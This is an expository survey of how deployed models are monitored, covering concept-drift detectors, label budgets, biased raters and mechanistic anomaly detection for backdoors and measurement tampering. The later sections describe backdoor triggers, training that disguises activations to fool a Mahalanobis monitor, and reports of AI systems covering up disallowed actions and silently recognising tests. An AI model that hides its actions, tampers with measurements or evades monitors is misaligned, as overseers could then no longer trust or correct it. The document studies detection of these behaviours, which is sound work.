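Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that error-rate detectors are much less reliable than one might expect from such simple methods. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point. They did this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. One type gave every example of a chosen class the label of another class, which is pure concept shift. Another swapped the input columns. The table gives average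 F1 scores for abrupt changes. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes caught, and a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | What it monitors | Labels swapped | Inputs rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Model errors | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| STEPD | Model errors | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| ADWIN | Model errors | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| DDM | Model errors | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs only | 0.00 | 0.98 |

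The input-only detector was nearly perfect when the inputs changed but useless when only the labels did, as expected of a monitor that doesn't use labels. The other detectors had every label and still did badly when labels were swapped. SEED caught 58% of the abrupt swaps and DDM caught 21%. GMA caught them all, but more than 90% of its alarms were false.

The test was harder than many real cases in one respect, because the classifier kept learning from every labelled example. It would have begun to correct itself after each swap, so the rise in errors was probably brief. A deployed model that nobody retrains keeps making the same errors, which gives a detector more time to detect them.

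*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors on 16 datasets with default settings and found that none was best overall. ADWIN caught the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while DDM gave fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. The results also depended on the model being monitored. On one artificial stream, DDM gave a false alarm about every 238,000 examples when monitoring a naive Bayes classifier and about every 1,400 when monitoring a decision tree. A developer therefore can't expect a detector's published false-alarm rate to hold for a different model.

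### Detectors that need few labels

Both benchmarks supply the correct label immediately after each prediction, but few deployed systems can get labels that quickly. Several detectors are designed to work with a small fraction of the labels.

The cheapest approach is to buy labels only when a monitor that doesn't use labels raises an alarm. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) uses a first test on the inputs or the classifier's uncertainty, and a second test on labelled cases to confirm or reject the alarm. The second test removes many false alarms but can't detect a change that the first one missed. Under pure concept shift, only a false alarm would make the system request labels. Yu, Wang and Príncipe report better results than DDM's with far fewer labels, presumably because the changes in their benchmarks also affected the inputs.

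*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes CDSeer, a detector that collects labels on a regular schedule, whether or not anything looks unusual. The detector groups the latest 1,000 inputs into clusters, and an expert labels one input from each. CDSeer then spreads these labels to nearby unlabelled inputs and trains a second model, the inspector, on the result. It raises an alarm if the inspector's predictions begin to differ more often from those of the deployed model.

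One test used network-congestion data from the telecoms company Ericsson, in which the correct answers changed twice while the distribution of inputs stayed the same. CDSeer found both changes using labels for 0.6% of the cases, and 71% of its alarms were correct. An earlier detector, ECHO, also found both, but it used labels for 48% of the cases and only 14% of its alarms were correct. A standard test with every label gave no false alarms but found only one of the changes. Two changes are too few to establish a detection rate. On two artificial datasets, also with two changes each, CDSeer's recall was 80%.

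CDSeer also assumes that neighbouring cases have the same correct answer, because it spreads each expert label to the cases around it. Familiar-looking errors can violate this assumption. If people with many store cards are a small minority within a cluster of safe borrowers, the expert will probably label a safe borrower, and the program will mark the card users as safe too.

*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) addresses such local changes by dividing the label budget in two. One part goes to places where the model has recently been wrong. The program picks an earlier labelled case with probability proportional to its squared error, then requests a label for a point close to it. If three past cases have errors of 1, 1 and 3, it picks the third 82% of the time.

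For the other part of the budget, the program divides the range of inputs into cells and favours those that have gone longest without a label. With 100 cells and ten such labels a week, each cell gets one about every ten weeks on average. Without these labels, the program would keep checking inputs where the model is known to make errors and might never recheck a group for whom the model used to be right. Pyeon and colleagues report that the method needed fewer labels than its competitors in simulations and on British electricity prices. However, the method can request a label for any input, while a lender can only choose among people who apply.

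Another way to save labels is to let a machine label everything and use people to measure its mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* estimates the error rate as

machine's rate on unaudited cases + (true rate − machine's rate) on audited cases

Suppose an AI judge calls 4% of 10,000 chatbot answers bad. People audit another 400 answers at random and find 28 bad, or 7%. The judge flags 14 of the same 400, or 3.5%. Adding the 3.5-point difference to the judge's original 4% gives an estimate of 7.5% bad answers overall. If the people agree with all 14 flags, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 using the 400 human labels alone. Reaching that precision without the judge would take about 740 human labels.

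The method allows for a biased judge, even one whose bias changes over time, because each new audit measures the bias again. The full method also multiplies the judge's rates by a factor chosen from past data, so it can give a poor judge little weight. It limits the chance of a false alarm without assuming anything about the judge's quality.

Its alarm can still be slow, because it responds to the average error rate since deployment. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 90 weeks and then jumps to 15%, and the developer tolerates an average up to two percentage points above the original 5%. Even with unlimited labels, the average takes 23 weeks to pass 7%. A developer could shorten the delay by restarting the average regularly, but this would create more chances for a false alarm.

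### Telling concept shift from covariate shift

A rising error rate doesn't show which kind of shift caused it, and the remedies differ. The lender can respond to a covariate shift by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new applicants, but after a concept shift the old labels are out of date.

With a labelled batch from each period, a lender can separate the two. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, use the fact that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between new and old cases splits into two parts:

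KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X)

The method trains one classifier to tell new cases from old ones using only their inputs, and another using inputs and labels together. The first estimates KL(X), the second estimates the total divergence, and the difference estimates KL(Y|X), the part due to changes in the labels for given inputs. If the default rate among otherwise identical applicants rises from 10% to 20%, KL(X) is zero and KL(Y|X) is about 0.044.

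Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, do something similar for cases that arrive one at a time. Their method runs two series of bets of the kind used in conformal test martingales, both against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. With labelled cases, the score is the size of the model's error, and an unusually large error has a p-value near 0. Each bet multiplies the current capital by

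1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1, so the expected capital after the next bet equals the current capital. A process with this property is a martingale, like the fortune of a gambler in a fair game. But if large errors become common, the bets pay off, and 14 p-values of 0.1 in a row turn a capital of 1 into 111, enough for an alarm under a 1% limit on false alarms.

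The first series of bets uses only inputs. Its score is the distance from a new input to its nearest neighbour among earlier ones, so this is a novelty detector. The second series uses labelled cases, as above. When the first series has won enough to suggest that the inputs have changed, WATCH trains a classifier on old and new inputs to estimate

w(x) = new density of x / old density of x

and the second series then weights each old case by w(x) when it computes p-values.

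Suppose the model makes large errors on half of its elderly customers and on nobody else. Elderly customers were 10% of the old cases and are 50% of the new ones. Without weights, 5% of the old cases have large errors, so each large error among the new cases looks suspicious. With weights, the figure is 25%, the same rate we would expect among the new customers if the relation between inputs and answers hasn't changed. The second series therefore tests a narrower hypothesis, that P(Y|X) is unchanged and the estimated weights are correct.

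| Bets on inputs | Weighted bets on labelled cases | Diagnosis in WATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Lose | Lose | No change detected |
| Win | Lose | Mild covariate shift, which the weights can correct |
| Win | Win | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Lose | Win | Concept shift |

The third diagnosis is too narrow. A recession that changes both who applies for loans and who repays them would make both series of bets win, and WATCH would label it an extreme covariate shift. The fourth diagnosis is more informative, though the bets on inputs might also lose because nearest-neighbour distance is insensitive to the change.

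The researchers changed the mix of patients in medical spending data in a way that left the model's prediction intervals reliable. The unweighted bets raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted bets did not. The researchers also measured how quickly each method detected a concept shift on three datasets, with a 1% limit on false alarms. WATCH needed 116, 190 and 173 labelled cases on average, while an earlier betting method that tracks how often the true answer falls outside the prediction interval needed 537, 603 and 803.

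Most of this advantage disappears under a looser rule that allows about one false alarm every 20,000 cases. The delays were then 102, 156 and 143 cases for WATCH and 111, 154 and 193 for its competitor. The weights help to avoid unnecessary alarms and diagnose the cause, but they don't speed up detection, since unweighted bets were just as fast.

These delays are measured in labelled cases, so a lender that audits a random tenth of its loans would have to make about 1,160 loans to get the 116 labels needed for the alarm. WATCH also needs good weights. In one artificial example, a logistic regression could not separate the old and new inputs, and its poor weights caused an alarm that a neural network's weights avoided. The program also reuses one fixed set of old cases for all its weighted p-values, so the limit on false alarms strictly holds only if that set represents the old distribution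 of errors exactly, which is approximately true when the set is large. Since the score is a single number, WATCH can miss the kinds of shift that Hallberg Szabadváry's theorems describe.

### Labels that come late or never

Labels can arrive too late to be useful. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) models a mental-health classifier that handles 300 cases a day while the share of its positive predictions that are correct falls from 78% to below 70%. None of the input monitors gave a reliable signal. A detector with immediate labels raised an alarm soon after the decline began, and one with labels a week late raised an alarm several steps later. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the detector had raised no alarm by the time the simulation ended. With a one-year delay, the classifier makes more than 100,000 predictions before the first outcome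 is known.

Whether a delay in labels matters depends on how fast the correct answers change. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay by the duration of the change. If fraudsters switch tactics over two weeks and banks confirm fraud after eight, the ratio is 4, and the first confirmed cases of the new tactic arrive long after the switch ends. At a ratio of 0.25, labels arrive while the change is still happening.

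Until fresh labels arrive, a developer may fall back on estimates based on the model's confidence, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that these typically overstate performance under concept shift.

A delay that is the same for all cases only makes the estimate out of date. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that the estimate becomes biased when the model's decision or the label itself affects which labels arrive. Loans have both problems. Suppose 100 of 1,000 two-year loans will default, 40 of them in the first six months. After six months, the lender has 40 confirmed outcomes, all of them defaults, because no borrower has finished repaying. The confirmed outcomes alone give a default rate of 100%, and treating the other 960 loans as repaid gives 4%, but the true rate is 10%. It is fairer to compare the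 new loans with earlier loans at the same age. If 2% of those had defaulted by six months, the new loans are defaulting at twice the rate.

Some labels never arrive. A lender doesn't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so it can't tell from its own records whether it has become too strict. It can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject, but it must accept the losses. About 300 such loans would give a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 1% of these applicants, and measuring how well that group repays would take far more loans.

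### When labelers share the proxy's error

All of these calculations treat the labels as correct. If labelers recognize only a share d of the failures they examine, the effective failure rate falls to pd, and the number of labels needed to catch one failure rises to about 3/(pd). For a 1% failure rate, labelers who recognize one failure in five need 1,497 labels, while those who recognize four in five need 373. In this case, it is worth paying up to about four times as much per label for the better-informed judgment. If labelers recognize no failures, no number of labels is enough.

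Adding more raters doesn't correct a bias they share. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of preferring the answer that agrees with a mistaken user, the majority will prefer it about 98% of the time. A drift detector that uses these labels would also miss the error, since the labels match the reward model's predictions.

An auditor can estimate d by mixing cases with known errors into the labelers' work. If the labelers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, d is about 20%. The true d may be lower, because planted errors are often easier to spot than those in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where RLHF made wrong answers more convincing.

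The extra information that helps depends on the error. A rater who knows the correct answer is less likely to accept a persuasive wrong one, and hidden tests can expose code written to pass the visible tests. For the rolled-over loans, the auditor has to look beyond the repayment record and trace whether the money came from the borrower or a new loan.

Such checks are expensive, but the formula that corrects an AI judge can also correct ordinary raters. Suppose raters find 2% of 5,000 answers bad. They also find 2% bad in a further random sample of 400, but specialists with more time and access to sources re-examine those 400 and find 8% bad. The corrected estimate is 2% + (8% − 2%) = 8%. By checking 400 answers, the specialists find a problem that another 5,000 ordinary labels would have missed, provided that they don't share the raters' error.

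AI critique can also help, as it did with WATCH. The first four public versions of the paper, which had passed peer review, included a false theorem that the weighted p-values are independent under any null hypothesis for which the weights are correct. While preparing the fifth version, the researchers had the AI model Claude Opus 5 review the theory, which led them to the gap. They then added the missing condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. The covariate-shift hypothesis in the experiments satisfies this condition, so the correction did not affect the experimental results.

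This single success doesn't show how often AI critique finds errors or raises false objections. AI critics can also share a proxy's bias, as Gemma did when it rewarded sycophancy despite instructions. With WATCH, though, the model helped draft a counterexample with only three observations, in which a gambler could expect to gain 8.3% on a bet that should have been fair. The researchers could check that arithmetic themselves, so they didn't have to rely on the model's judgment.

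## Detecting an unusual reason behind a familiar output

An audit label shows whether an output is right. When nobody can judge the output reliably, a developer may still be able to check how the model arrived at it. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags when a model reaches a familiar output through unusual internal processing. In principle, it could catch exploits that receive low novelty scores and look ordinary to human raters.

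### A diamond on camera

Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has computed but doesn't output.

Suppose a vault holds a diamond and several cameras, and a model predicts very accurately what the cameras will record over the next hour. The owner could use the model to choose a security plan for which it predicts an untouched diamond on every camera. But the cameras will also show a diamond if a thief swaps the real one for a good fake or tampers with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same in all these cases, so neither inspecting them nor computing a novelty score from them can show which plan protects the diamond.

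The calculation behind the pictures should differ, though. If the model simulates physics, it normally predicts a steady image because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, the image stays steady only because the robber built the fake to reflect light the same way. ARC therefore proposes to use cases without tampering to find the normal explanation, and then check whether it still holds for each new case.

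To state this formally, let f be a function that takes an input x and returns a number. It combines the model with some property of its output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let D be a trusted dataset, on which f varies around its average E[f] for reasons that the developer accepts as normal. Given a new input x\*, the question is how much of the deviation

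f(x\*) − E[f]

those normal reasons account for.

Suppose a reward model gives points for helpfulness and, because of an unnoticed flaw, extra points for a certain code phrase. No trusted answer contains the phrase. Trusted answers average 5 points, and the best ones often get 9. A new answer also gets 9, which is a familiar score, but 5.5 of its points come from helpfulness and 3.5 from the phrase. Helpfulness therefore accounts for only 0.5 of the 4 points it scores above average.

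Christiano contrasts this with ordinary outlier detection, which checks whether x\* itself looks unusual. The goal here is to detect whether f handles x\* unusually. A model may behave normally on an outlier or oddly on an innocuous input. For example, a lender's model that has never processed a freelancer's application might still weigh the income and debts in its usual way. It might also have a bug that makes it ignore the debts on a few applications that look ordinary.

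A real network doesn't come with separate totals for helpfulness and code phrases, so someone has to find the explanation. Christiano wrote that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and suggested some easier problems for experiments in the meantime. One is to detect backdoors. A researcher trains a model to misbehave only when its input contains a hidden trigger, and the detector has to recognize triggered inputs after studying only clean ones. Another is to distinguish between natural causes of the same output. For example, a character in a model's story may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because the character would not know it.

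### Early tests with tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses short Python programs as examples, each representing the vault as a list that starts with a diamond in it. Code belonging to a "protector" and a "robber" then changes the list. The three measurements taken afterwards are the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond".

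In one program, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the other two checks so that they always indicate a diamond. The robber's code then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, built from 29 simple kinds of action that never falsify the measurements. Another 20,000 programs also draw on 76 harder kinds, and in 10% of these programs all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone. A detector can train on every program and its measurements, but not on the diamond's actual location. The benchmark tests how well the detector separates cases where the diamond is present from cases where it is gone when all the measurements are positive.

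Another of the four datasets consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target. In some, the AI plans to fool the auditor instead of earning the money. On most of the datasets, the researchers' detection techniques beat simple baselines but did worse than a model trained on the true labels. A base model trained to predict the measurements could therefore learn to recognize tampering, but the techniques did not fully extract that ability without true labels.

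Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so the benchmark does not show what a model would do if it learned to tamper. Later experiments have mostly used models that researchers trained to produce some outputs in an abnormal way.

### Fitting the distribution of normal activations

In practice, most detectors don't use an explanation of the output. The developer runs the trusted cases through the model and records its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. The detector measures a new case's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average at each layer, combines the distances into one score, and flags the case if the score is high.

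This calculation is almost the same as a novelty score on a network's features. The difference is that the developer chooses reference cases they trust the model to handle in the right way, and hopes that unusual reasoning will produce unusual activations.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many versions of this method. They fine-tuned the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions that mention a character's name. The training data gave correct answers for 16 "Alice-like" names and answers from a faulty rule for 16 "Bob-like" names. In the addition task, for instance, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

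The trusted cases used the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test cases used the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. A detector therefore had to accept normal answers to harder questions with new names, and flag uses of Bob's rule without having seen an example.

"Online" detectors used only the trusted cases, while "offline" detectors also used the test cases, without labels showing which were Bob's. The best offline detector, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the trusted cases vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test cases vary most and gives extra weight to distances along it. Its mean AUROC across tasks was 0.791 on Llama and 0.936 on Mistral, compared with 0.762 and 0.852 for the best online detectors.

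The offline method has an advantage here that it may lack in practice, because Bob's cases are common in the test data and all follow one rule within each task. They can therefore shift the activations in a shared direction. An anomaly that occurs once, or takes a different form each time, would not produce a shared shift.

Performance also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives the AUROC of the best online detector for each task, out of eight tried on Mistral and ten on Llama. Choosing the best detector after the test makes these numbers somewhat too high.

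| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.976 to 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.957 | 0.558 (rule not learned) |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.952 | 0.583 (rule not learned) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 (rule not learned) |

No detector worked on every task with both models. In three cases, Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no anomalous behavior to find. Llama had learned Bob's rule for populations, but the detectors still did little better than guessing there.

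The opposite problem arose with Mistral on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Mistral failed to learn Bob's faulty rule, but the best online detector still separated Bob's cases from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.999. The detector must have relied on some other difference, presumably the names.

Johnston and colleagues had added the extra names because they suspected this kind of shortcut. Earlier work by the research group EleutherAI used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could get a perfect score from the name in the prompt alone. Detectors in that work averaged 0.95. When Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions using one standard detector on Mistral, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

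Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. On those questions, quantum entropy still separated Bob's cases from Alice's on Mistral with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.964 on questions where their answers differed. A detector of unusual reasons should flag a right answer that comes from a bad rule, but a lender who only wants to know which predictions are wrong would count that flag as a false alarm.

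Running several detectors together may not help much. Two methods that score activations differently mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers (their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97). Detectors that estimate how the output would change if parts of the network were altered gave a more independent signal (a correlation of 0.60), but simply combining them with the activations did not improve the results.

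Anomalies were harder to detect in Llama, the more capable of the two models. Johnston and colleagues say this could be a general trend, but testing two small models isn't enough to establish one. They conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but aren't yet ready for higher-stakes uses.

### Comparing responses to changed weights

A developer or an attacker can also train a model so that its activations look normal while it misbehaves. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore use a different signal in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each one affects the loss, which measures how improbable the changed model finds the original output. If two outputs rely on the same internal mechanisms, the same changes should disturb both.

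Suppose four such changes raise the loss on a trusted picture of an airplane by 1, 3, 2 and 4 units. On another ordinary airplane they raise it by 2, 4, 3 and 5 units, so its correlation with the trusted picture is 1. A third picture gets the label "airplane" only because of a hidden trigger. Its loss rises by 2, 4, 4 and 2 units, so its correlation with the trusted picture is 0. The simplest version of the detector averages a new case's correlations with all the trusted cases and flags the case when the average is low.

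The main tests used backdoors. The table compares the method with the best of four activation-based detectors on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based AUROC | Keenan and colleagues' AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed phrase, with training to disguise the activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

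The disguise lowered the AUROC of the standard Mahalanobis detector, which it was designed to fool, from 0.943 on the undisguised phrase to 0.660 on the disguised one. But nobody trained the model to fool the new method, so the method's perfect score doesn't show that it would work against an attack aimed at it. An optimizer rewarded for avoiding the alarm amounts to such an attack.

Keenan and colleagues also tried the Alice and Bob addition task and separated the two characters perfectly. They used an offline version of the method, and the trusted and test questions were equally hard, so the result is not comparable with the scores from the harder test. The method is also slow. On Gemma it takes about 12 seconds per case, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, and on Llama 3.1 8B it takes 26 seconds. The researchers suggest running a faster monitor first and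 using their method only on the cases it flags.

### Normal reasoning about new problems

A model may also process a case unusually for a good reason, such as a harder question. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population task, one direction separated Bob's cases from Alice's, and another clearly separated Alice's hard questions from her easy ones, although the model was answering both kinds of question properly. EleutherAI suspects that the second direction tracks city size, since the hard questions were about smaller places.

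The AUROCs above don't measure the false alarms that this could cause, because they compare hard normal cases with hard anomalous ones. A deployed detector needs a threshold, and the developer may have only easy cases to set it with. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with an SD of 1, and average 0 for easy normal cases, 3 for hard normal cases and 6 for hard anomalous cases. The AUROC on hard cases is then 0.98, but a threshold that flags 5% of the easy normal cases also flags about 91% of the hard normal ones.

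Adding hard cases to the trusted set would fix this if someone could confirm that the model handles them properly. Often nobody can, which is why the developer wanted the detector.

Looking at how a model responds to changed weights doesn't remove the problem. In a map of one image classifier, Keenan and colleagues found that pictures from a different dataset formed their own clusters, far from both ordinary and backdoored pictures. A modified version of their method was also a fairly good novelty detector, with an AUROC of 0.865 on a standard benchmark where the best ordinary detector reached 0.906. The map could separate several kinds of anomaly once it had many examples of each, but we can't tell from a single low correlation whether a picture contains a hidden trigger or is merely unfamiliar.

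### When the normal reason is the wrong one

Concept shift doesn't cause unusual processing for these detectors to find. A network's activations depend only on its input and weights, so the proof that monitors without labels can't respond to pure concept shift applies here too.

An error learned from biased labels is just as hard to find. One example is the reward model that learned from its raters to give about 0.41 extra points for agreeing with a mistaken user. A new answer that does this gets the extra points in the usual way. Because agreement is one of the model's normal reasons for a higher score, the normal reasons account for the whole deviation.

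Removing cases with mistaken users from the trusted set might not help. If agreement also adds 0.41 points to the reward when the user is right, it remains part of the normal explanation. The developer would need trusted cases in which agreement didn't affect the reward, and this reward model may not produce any.

Whether a detector can catch the rolled-over loans depends on what data the model receives and which loans the lender trusts. Suppose the model receives complete account histories, and an auditor has traced the repayments in the trusted set to the borrowers' own money. If the model classifies a rolled-over loan as repaid because a new loan paid it off, that reason is unusual and a detector could flag it. If the model receives only the final repayment record, it can't distinguish the two kinds of loan. If the trusted set already includes rolled-over loans, paying off one loan with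 another counts as normal.

Keenan and colleagues tested the effect of such contamination on an image classifier. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the same hidden trigger as the test pictures, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the averaging version of their detector, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that compares each picture with one class at a time. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect. A few unnoticed exploits may therefore be tolerable, but if a proxy has always rewarded an exploit, that exploit is likely to make up much more than 5% of some parts of its data.

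### Mechanisms that may be impossible to tell apart

Even when two reasons are clearly different, there may be no practical way to tell which one applies. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n, where n is the number being tested and a is a random smaller number. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail after a few choices of a. But Carmichael numbers, which are composite, pass for every a.

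The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat test because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. A prime n passes more simply, because its only prime factor is n, and n − 1 always divides itself. Someone who uses the Fermat test to search for a prime with some rare property could end up with a Carmichael number, much as the vault's owner could end up with a plan that fools the cameras.

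Better tests can tell 561 from a prime. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1. For a prime n, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave 1, so 561 is not prime. But mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found such tests in the 1970s. Understanding every step of the Fermat test would not help them distinguish 561 from a prime, since the steps are the same for both. A network could likewise learn a calculation that works for two different reasons when no one has a way to find a check that tells those reasons apart.

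ARC knew of no case in which no known efficient test could tell two clearly distinct mechanisms apart. But it gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. One fallback is to install so many independent cameras and other sensors that fooling them all is harder than guarding the diamond.

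The example is a worst case, and ARC wanted methods that work even in such cases. The example doesn't explain why detectors struggled with Llama's answers about populations, where the prompt names the character and the model had learned which rule to use.

### Where the approach stands in 2026

ARC has largely moved on to other problems. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by a member of ARC that was online by June 2026, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner". According to the post, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, although many of the member's colleagues remain optimistic. ARC now works mainly on estimating a network's average behavior from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. It hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically, even if no test has triggered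 such a failure.

The large AI companies have become more interested in monitors that read activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks towards safety work that should produce useful results within 18 months. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Lindsey also reports that AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions, so researchers no longer have to write all their examples of concealment by hand.

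Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates activations into ordinary language. The researchers train two copies of a language model together. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which pushes the description to include the information in the activations. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model had sometimes recognized it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other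 methods.

A readable description might expose a bad reason even when it is the model's usual one, which a detector that looks for departures from normal can't do. If the description showed that a reward model favored an answer because it agreed with the user, a person could object without a trusted case for comparison. But the description has to be accurate, and the training does not directly reward accuracy. Even an accurate description of the model's activations could not reveal concept shift.

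Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools on its deployed models, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.
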